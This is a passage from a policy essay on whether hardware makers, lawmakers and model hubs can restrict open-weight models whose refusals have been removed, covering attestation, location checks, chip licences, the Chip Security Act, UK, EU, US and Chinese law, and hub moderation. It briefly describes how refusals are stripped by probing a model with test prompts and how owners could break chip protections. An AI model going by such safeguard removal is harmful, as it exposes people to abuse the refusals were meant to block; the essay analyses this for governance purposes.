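Ansari argues in *Beyond Training* that attestation can also reveal a modified model, because a signed report on the altered version would not match one on the original. But this helps only if someone expects a particular model and can refuse to deal with a machine that runs another. A person who deliberately runs a modified model at home has no reason to ask for the report.

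Owners may also find ways to break the protection. Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in SGX, Intel's system for isolating sensitive programs, and a RAND report that Ansari cites warns that the H100's features don't protect the chip from physical attack. Ansari replies that a control only has to make evasion more expensive than compliance, and that even a government would struggle to alter thousands of chips one by one.

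That is a good argument about a data centre with thousands of chips, but someone who runs a model at home has only one chip to unlock. If the flaw is in the software, one expert can also publish a program that unlocks everyone's chips, as NiceHash did.

### What current designs are meant to do

Most of the hardware designs under discussion are meant to help governments find smuggled chips or check large training runs by companies and other countries, not to restrict modified open-weight models.

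| Design | What it checks | Main target | Readiness, according to Ansari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | Distance from known servers | Smuggled AI chips | Near-term, in software |
| Operating licence | Whether an authority has renewed permission | Chips in barred countries, unapproved training | Needs research |
| Attestation | Which software the chip has loaded | Data-centre chips | Near-term commercially, needs research against hostile owners |
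| Metering | Number of calculations | Large training runs | Needs research |

A location check uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. A server sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply:

maximum distance in km = 300 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a server after 10 milliseconds, it is within 1,500 km of that server. Dorsey (2026) says in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have demonstrated this method of locating chips on H100s. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers could do this for less than $1 million over several years. The method is fairly mature, but it shows only where a chip is. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also discusses measuring the size of an AI workload or its hours of operation, but neither measurement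 would identify a model whose refusals have been removed.

Hardware makers could build chips that stop working altogether when an operating licence expires. In one design Ansari describes, 10,000 small security blocks each shut down part of the chip when their allowance of use runs out. At 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would take up 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%. Ansari suspects that they would have to be larger to resist tampering, but space on the chip doesn't seem to be the main obstacle.

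Another design slows a chip to 1% of its performance when its licence expires. If an RTX 3060 ran everything at 1% of its speed, the model in the earlier example would produce less than one token a second. But the owner could run the model on the computer's main processor instead, where ordinary desktop memory delivers about 50 GB a second, enough for up to 10 tokens a second.

A licence would have to cover ordinary processors as well as graphics chips, and those of several companies. Lee and colleagues found that the version for Nvidia chips made up only 24.3% of downloads of llama.cpp's ready-made versions for particular kinds of hardware. This is a rough guide to what users own, because it leaves out people who get llama.cpp inside another application. Still, a control on Nvidia's chips alone would probably miss many machines.

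### US legislation and Nvidia's stance on kill switches

The leading US proposal, the Chip Security Act, is about smuggling. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 covers advanced chips that companies export or transfer within a foreign country (quoted in Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a way of verifying whether someone had diverted the chips. Site inspections or location checks would be enough, and the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) also lists written certifications by American companies. None of these measures would affect a model on an American's home computer.

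The bill isn't law yet. In July 2026 the Office of Senator Jim Banks posted a report that the Senate would add it to the annual defence bill (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). By mid-October the full House and a Senate committee had each passed their own version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). Rehman wrote on 18 November that negotiations over the chip provisions were continuing and that the final text was due in December.

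Nvidia has said publicly that it wants "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." in its chips. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill of that name, replies that the bill "explicitly forbids" such mechanisms. But the clause it quotes only rules out reading the bill as requiring anything that hinders a chip's functions, such as a kill switch, so companies would still be free to install one.

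In private, Nvidia seems less doubtful about tracking than its industry association, which had called the bill's tracking measures "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to the magazine.

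Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced graphics chip, with a check before the chip could connect. This comes closer to controlling use, but it would apply only to advanced chips, and the licence wouldn't depend on which model the owner runs. Nvidia's mining limiter shows that the company will restrict its products when that suits its business. But Nvidia has much less to gain from restricting modified models, because they give people a reason to buy its cards.

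### Does the problem pass from software to hardware?

*Beyond Training* concludes that software-based governance can't cover a model on a private machine with no network supervision. Ansari says the fallback is to govern the hardware, and refers readers to the earlier hardware taxonomy.

However, the hardware taxonomy doesn't offer a working control for such a machine. The measures Ansari rates as ready to use are cloud records, workload classification, power monitoring, trade data, site inspections, cloud access rules, export controls and reporting requirements. Most of these depend on a cloud company or a large facility. Export controls can limit which chips reach a country, but not what a buyer does with a permitted one. An electricity company couldn't tell from power use whether the machine was running a chatbot or a video game.

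Off-switches and hardware licences could in principle work on a private machine, but Ansari rates both as needing research. Ansari also acknowledges that most of the mechanisms in the paper concern training, and that nobody has yet produced a full framework for governing the use of trained models through hardware. Hardware controls therefore can't yet solve the problem that software governance leaves to them. Ansari mentions that a security system from the chip designer Arm might help monitor models on local devices, but treats this as a marginal case.

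Passing enforcement on to hardware makers makes more sense for the largest models. Even at 4 bits, the 405-billion-parameter Llama needs at least four 80 GB H100s, and few individuals own such machines. But according to Ansari, the H100's attestation doesn't yet cover work that runs across several chips. Cloud companies also already know who rents these machines.

### How long a new control would take to spread

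Even a perfect control would apply only to new machines. If people replaced a fifth of all computers each year and every new one had the control, at most 3 × 20% = 60% of computers would have it after three years. That maximum assumes nobody replaces a machine that already has the control. If replacements happened at random, the share after n years would be 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 49% after three years.

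| Years after sales begin | Highest possible share | Share with random replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 60% | 49% |
| 5 | 100% | 67% |
| 10 | 100% | 89% |

If the makers of only half of new computers took part, all of these figures would halve. Makers would also have to develop the control before sales could begin. Ansari cites an estimate that building calculation meters into AI chips would take 18 months to 4 years, and that the meters would take another 4 years to become widespread. If a control for home computers took as long to develop, the three-year point in the table would come four and a half to seven years after work started.

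The share among people who run modified models would probably be lower still, because they could keep an old computer or buy a used one. An RTX 3060 from 2021 has 12 GB of memory, enough for a model with 8 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each. Developers also keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of performance, so an old card can run better models now than when it was new. Owners of old machines would mainly be unable to run models too large for their memory.

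### Why copiers can recognise banknotes

Hardware makers have cooperated on at least one restriction of this kind. In 2002 Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, found that a colour copier would not copy a pattern of five small rings that many countries print on their banknotes. In 2004 Adobe acknowledged that its image editor Photoshop contained a detector from a group of central banks. That detector appears to look for a different mark. Both checks work offline and bother few people, since most have no lawful reason to copy banknotes.

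Central banks design their notes, so they can put the same mark on every one, and a forger has to reproduce the visible design for a copy to look real. A developer can also put a mark in a model's weights, but if the mark survived the removal of refusals, it would be in both the ordinary and modified versions, and a device couldn't use it to tell them apart. If removing refusals erased the mark, the device would have to reject every unmarked model to block modified copies, including models that people had trained themselves.

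Banknote detection also depends on closed products. GIMP, a free, open-source image editor, has no detector, so someone blocked by Photoshop can open the picture in GIMP instead. A forger still needs a good printer, which may have its own check, but someone who wants to run a modified model can use the computer they already have.

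## Who may lawfully be made to act, and the arguments for and against

Most of the companies described so far restricted software by choice or because another company pressed them to. Governments can also order companies to act. The laws that come closest to covering modified models mostly concern tools made for a particular harm, or the pictures those tools produce. None clearly requires the maintainers of a general program such as llama.cpp to block a model.

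### British offences for tools made for abuse

In April 2026 the UK Parliament passed the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which creates two offences concerning image generators. Under one, anyone who makes, adapts, supplies or possesses a tool for making child sexual abuse images faces up to five years in prison. The tool can be a program, a service or "information in electronic form", which is broad enough to include a file of weights or an adapter.

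Because the offence includes possession, it applies to a copy on a private computer that never goes online. People have a defence if they didn't know what the file was and had no cause to suspect it, or if someone sent it unasked and they didn't keep it for long. The police still have to find the file. According to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*, the Act lets officers at the border make someone unlock a device if they reasonably suspect that it holds abuse material. The published Act lists the offence as "prospective", meaning it is not yet in force.

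The other offence covers tools for making fake intimate images and has applied since 29 June 2026. The Act sets a maximum of three years in prison for making, adapting or supplying such a tool. It criminalises possession only for child abuse tools, although Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties, criminal liability* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists possession for intimate image tools too. In their *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026), the ministers responsible explained that they were targeting the people who design and supply undressing tools rather than those who use them.

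A court would ask whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think someone had made or supplied the tool for this use. Suppliers can defend themselves by proving that they took all reasonable steps to prevent the tool from being used to make images of people without their consent. That will be hard for anyone who publishes an undressing adapter for download, because they can't see whose photos people use or stop them from turning off a filter.

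Model hubs have more protection, because under both offences a host is not liable for a user's upload if it didn't know what the file was and removes it promptly after finding out. A hub therefore doesn't have to inspect every model, but it can't ignore a specific warning. The offences also apply to British people and companies acting abroad, though a foreign hobbyist is probably much harder to prosecute.

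### Why a general program falls outside these offences

The British offences depend on a tool's purpose. In an amendment paper published by the UK Parliament, one member pointed out that a ban on models designed to make child abuse images does not cover general-purpose models that people can use to make such images. The amendment would have required companies offering generative AI to assess that risk.

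The same gap exists for software that runs models. People use llama.cpp to summarise documents and write code, so a reasonable person would not think its maintainers had made it for undressing people. A reasonable person could think that of a front end that came with an undressing model and advertised it. A language model that someone has altered to answer every question would also normally fall outside both offences, since it doesn't make images.

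Ministers can now extend Britain's Online Safety Act to "AI services". Lord Hanson told the House of Lords in March 2026 that doing so would create a consistent framework for holding companies to account (Parallel Parliament, 2026). But Osborne Clarke describes AI services as internet services that can produce AI-generated content. That description covers a chatbot website but not a model running offline on its owner's laptop.

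Parliament could pass a law requiring every runtime to check its models, but the check would have the same weaknesses as one the maintainers added voluntarily.

### European rules for hosts and model developers

The EU's Digital Services Act treats hosts much as the British offences do. A host is not liable for illegal material it doesn't know about, but it must act quickly once it learns of it, and governments can't require it to monitor everything its users upload. It must also give users reasons when it removes their material. Whether a model is illegal depends on other EU laws or on national ones, so in one country a hub may have to remove a model made to generate abuse images but have no duty to remove one that merely answers rude questions.

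The EU's AI Act places duties on the developers of general-purpose models. A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence can skip much of the technical documentation, but must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption doesn't apply to the most powerful models, those that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

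Someone who removes a model's refusals will almost never count as a developer under these rules. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest treating people who modify a model as its provider if they use more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. A common estimate of training compute is:

calculations = 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Training the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens took an estimated 7.2 × 10²³ calculations, so the limit, a third of that, is 2.4 × 10²³. Running 100,000 tokens of test prompts through the model to find the pattern behind its refusals takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ calculations, which is 150 million times fewer than the limit. An automated tool that repeated the process a thousand times would still be far below it.

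The AI Act also largely leaves runtimes unregulated. Companies that supply parts for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, normally have to help the system's maker comply, but the Act exempts people who publish free and open-source tools. It also exempts individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes from the duties it places on users. In March 2026, EU governments and the European Parliament both backed amending the Act to ban AI systems that make intimate images without consent, which would again target a purpose.

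### Laws about pictures and labels

The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes. Since 19 May 2026, websites and apps that mainly carry users' posts have had 48 hours to remove such an image after a valid request from the person it shows. A hub would have to take down such an image if it appeared as a sample on a model's page, but the Act doesn't require the hub to remove the model that made it.

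Britain is introducing a similar 48-hour limit, which Osborne Clarke says will apply to search services as well as platforms. A search engine would have to stop people from encountering a reported image, but it could still link to the software.

China gives app stores a more active role. Under labelling rules in force since September 2025, a store reviewing an app must ask the developer whether it generates content with AI and, if so, check the developer's labelling documents. The rules also forbid supplying tools for maliciously removing the labels. The rules are meant to help people recognise AI-generated material, so an app could label everything correctly and still run a model without refusals.

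| Law | Who must act | What triggers the duty | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK offence on child abuse image generators | Makers, suppliers and owners; hosts once they know | The tool's purpose | Passed, but listed as not yet in force |
| UK offence on undressing tools | Makers and suppliers; hosts once they know | The tool's apparent purpose | In force |
| EU Digital Services Act | Hosts | Knowledge of illegal material | In force |
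| EU AI Act, rules for general models | Developers | Releasing a model in the EU | In force, with fines possible since August |
| US Take It Down Act | Sites and apps with users' posts | A request about an image | In force |
| Chinese labelling rules | App stores and AI services | An app that generates content | In force |

### Published code and free speech in the United States

A US law against publishing a runtime would face a constitutional challenge. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs. The judges accepted that the program was speech, but found that the order was aimed at what the program did rather than the ideas it expressed.

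To justify a restriction of this second kind, the government has to show that it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and doesn't burden much more speech than necessary. A ban on distributing a model built to make sexual images of real children would have a good chance of passing this test, but a ban on distributing llama.cpp would probably fail because it would block a large software project to stop a small part of what people do with it.

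Model weights may get less free-speech protection than source code because a person can't read billions of numbers as an explanation of anything. But researchers do learn from studying weights, and US courts haven't settled the question.

Ordering maintainers to add a check to their software would raise another problem, because the government would be compelling them to write code. Apple objected to being compelled in this way in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to create software for unlocking a dead attacker's iPhone. The FBI got into the phone another way and dropped the case before an appeal court could rule. A government could avoid the problem by paying for a voluntary check or by requiring one only in products it buys.

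### Lawful accounts at banks and card companies

US policy on payments has moved towards protecting lawful customers. In August 2025 President Trump signed a "fair banking" order directing regulators to stop discouraging banks from serving customers on the grounds that it could damage the bank's reputation. The order also told regulators to look for banks that had turned customers away because of their politics, their religion, or lawful business the bank disfavoured for political reasons.

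The order might make it harder for officials to informally pressure banks. It would help a site in Civitai's position less, because a processor can present its concerns about model-sharing as a legal or financial risk rather than a political objection. The order also instructs federal agencies and doesn't give a rejected customer a new right to sue.

### The dispute over Chinese open-weight models

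In July 2026 the US government considered restricting models by country of origin. Officials accused Chinese developers of distilling closed American models (training their own models on the American models' answers) without permission. Huxiu's *通篇不提中国AI的公开信* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, additions to a trade blacklist called the Entity List, and a rule requiring American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models.

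Two groups of companies objected within days. In a letter, 179 start-ups warned that a ban could put many of them out of business, according to Huxiu's *中国开放权重与美国AI产业* (2026). Nearly half of the start-up products in the organisers' survey were built directly on Chinese open-weight models, though the organisers had an obvious interest in a high figure.

Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published the second letter on 24 July. They warned that restrictions could weaken competition and push more users towards Chinese AI (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). OpenAI signed later (TechRadar, *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*). By 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed (EconoTimes, 2026, *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits*). Many signatories sell chips, cloud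 computing or services that benefit from free models.

The letter's signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). They argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that openness lets more people find and fix weaknesses. In a commentary on the letter, Huxiu replies that weights aren't readable the way open-source code is. People can test an open model, but they can't inspect it line by line for a hidden flaw.

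In early August, Huxiu reported speculation that the government would control access to certain models instead of banning Chinese ones, with rules due by 30 September. On 29 October, EconoTimes still described the letter as an appeal against "premature" restrictions, which suggests that no general ban had taken effect.

The threatened measures would have very different effects on people who download models. The Entity List restricts what Americans may export to a company but not what they may download from it. The United States put Zhipu, the Chinese company behind Z.ai, on the list in January 2025, yet 18 months later Hugging Face openly used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in it had suffered. Full financial sanctions would ban most dealings with a developer, but the law behind them exempts "informational materials". Judges relied on that exemption in 2020 when they stopped a ban on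 TikTok. It is unclear whether the exemption covers model weights.

A ban based on a model's country of origin would also be a poor way to restrict modified models. It would stop American companies from using ordinary Qwen models but leave altered copies of Llama unrestricted.

### Whether hubs and other companies should police models

Gorwa and Veale suggest in *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) that model hubs could become "regulatory access points", where a government or the public can influence what happens to a model. In a 2022 case they describe, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained a model on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful forum and uploaded it to Hugging Face, which had no policy for such a case. The company's chief executive first suggested adding warnings and switching off the online demo, but staff later blocked access completely.

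The case shows that a hub can act without a new law, and why the decision is difficult. One user objected that "a model is a tool", and the same model that produces hate speech could help researchers learn to detect it. Gorwa and Veale accept that a model can both contain harmful material and serve purposes nobody foresaw, which makes it harder to judge than a photo or a post. They conclude that hubs need more staff and expertise to act fairly.

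One view in 2023 was that hubs fell into a gap between laws on platforms and laws on AI. British offences have since filled part of that gap for image tools. The best argument against going further is that a hub can see a model's description but not most of its uses. If the hub has to guess how a model will be used, it may remove useful models, while determined users find the file elsewhere.

Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which grew out of a 2024 workshop with GitHub, spreads responsibility more widely. It assigns 15 safety measures to developers, people who adapt models, hosts and application makers. To prevent intimate images made without consent, for example, developers would screen their training data, adapters would add filters, hosts would remove models built to make such images, and application makers would let people report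 abuse.

This division is sensible because one company's mistake needn't defeat the whole effort. But the tasks are voluntary, and the people who remove refusals are among those expected to preserve them. None of the four groups clearly includes the maintainers of a runtime. The Partnership on AI also acknowledges that monitoring may be infeasible when models run on people's own devices, and that enforcement through logins affects uploaders more than downloaders. It warns that checking every model before publication could turn a host into a publisher, which might make the host responsible for far more than it can review.

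Developers could try to bind everyone through their licences instead. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face and found that only 106 (21.2%) had an acceptable-use policy. Another 61.4% had permissive licences, such as MIT or Apache, which leave little or no room for such limits. Even a strict licence may be hard to enforce, because copyright may not protect weights.

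### Should responsibility follow control?

dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*, a blog post by the founder of the website software Drupal, argues that each person should answer for the choices they control. A developer controls testing and release, a distributor controls what it discloses about a file's origin, an application maker controls which tools the model can use, and a user controls deliberate misuse. The post compares this with road safety, where carmakers must meet safety standards, drivers need a licence, and in many American states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone.

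On this view, a runtime's maintainers shouldn't be held responsible for a scam that a stranger writes with their program, any more than Drupal's developers should be for a fraudulent website built with it. Someone who removes a model's refusals and advertises it for scams has made a choice that is much more relevant to responsibility.

The weakness of the argument is that the person with the most control may be anonymous, poor or abroad. Even if the police find a scammer, punishment doesn't return the victim's money. Lawmakers sometimes put duties on intermediaries for these reasons. But the comparison with a bar suggests a limit to those duties. A bartender can see that a customer is drunk, and a hub can read a page that advertises an undressing model, whereas llama.cpp's maintainers can't see what anybody runs.

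Under the post's proposal, a government could block a model's release only in exceptional cases, with clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger rather than shift access to another country or site. Someone worried about irreversible harm could reply that clear evidence may arrive only after the release, when nobody can recall the weights. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes a position between the two. According to the post, he denies wanting a ban on open-weight models but supports mandatory safety tests for any sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

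### Privacy, research and competition

Defenders of open weights stress competition as well as privacy and research. A small business can change suppliers without losing the model, and Casper and colleagues add that wide access spreads power.

These are strong arguments against restricting open-weight models in general, but they are much weaker as a defence of a file made to generate fake nude images of classmates, because removing it does almost no harm to researchers and businesses. Child-safety groups also have evidence that delay is harmful. The British charity IWF (2026) found more AI-generated child abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in the whole of 2025. The figure doesn't show which models people used, and better detection may explain part of the rise.

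Models that never refuse are the hardest to legislate for, because the same file can help a security team examine an attack and help a criminal plan one. A law based on a model's purpose will usually not cover them, while a law based on what a model could do would affect both the security team and the criminal.

### Private companies deciding what lawful users may run

If governments don't set the limits, companies may set them through their own terms. A card processor can demand the removal of lawful adult art, as happened to Civitai, and an app store can reject a program that breaks no law. The people affected didn't elect these companies and may have no useful way to appeal. The problem would be worse if one company controlled the main hub, a leading runtime and the chips.

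Companies can fairly reply that they have rights too. Nobody should have to host a model they find repugnant, and removing it from a hub doesn't stop its maker from publishing it elsewhere. Companies can also act within hours, while Parliament took months to pass the British offences, some of which still have no start date. These arguments are convincing when users have several good alternatives, but much less so for an iPhone owner who depends on a single store.

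Laws can give companies a clearer and narrower rule to follow, but they can also make them overcautious. Under the British offences, a host risks prosecution if it wrongly keeps an undressing tool after a warning, but faces no penalty for wrongly deleting an ordinary image model. The Take It Down Act likewise protects platforms that remove lawful images in good faith. The EU's requirement to give reasons partly corrects this imbalance, because a user who knows why a model was removed can challenge the specific reason.
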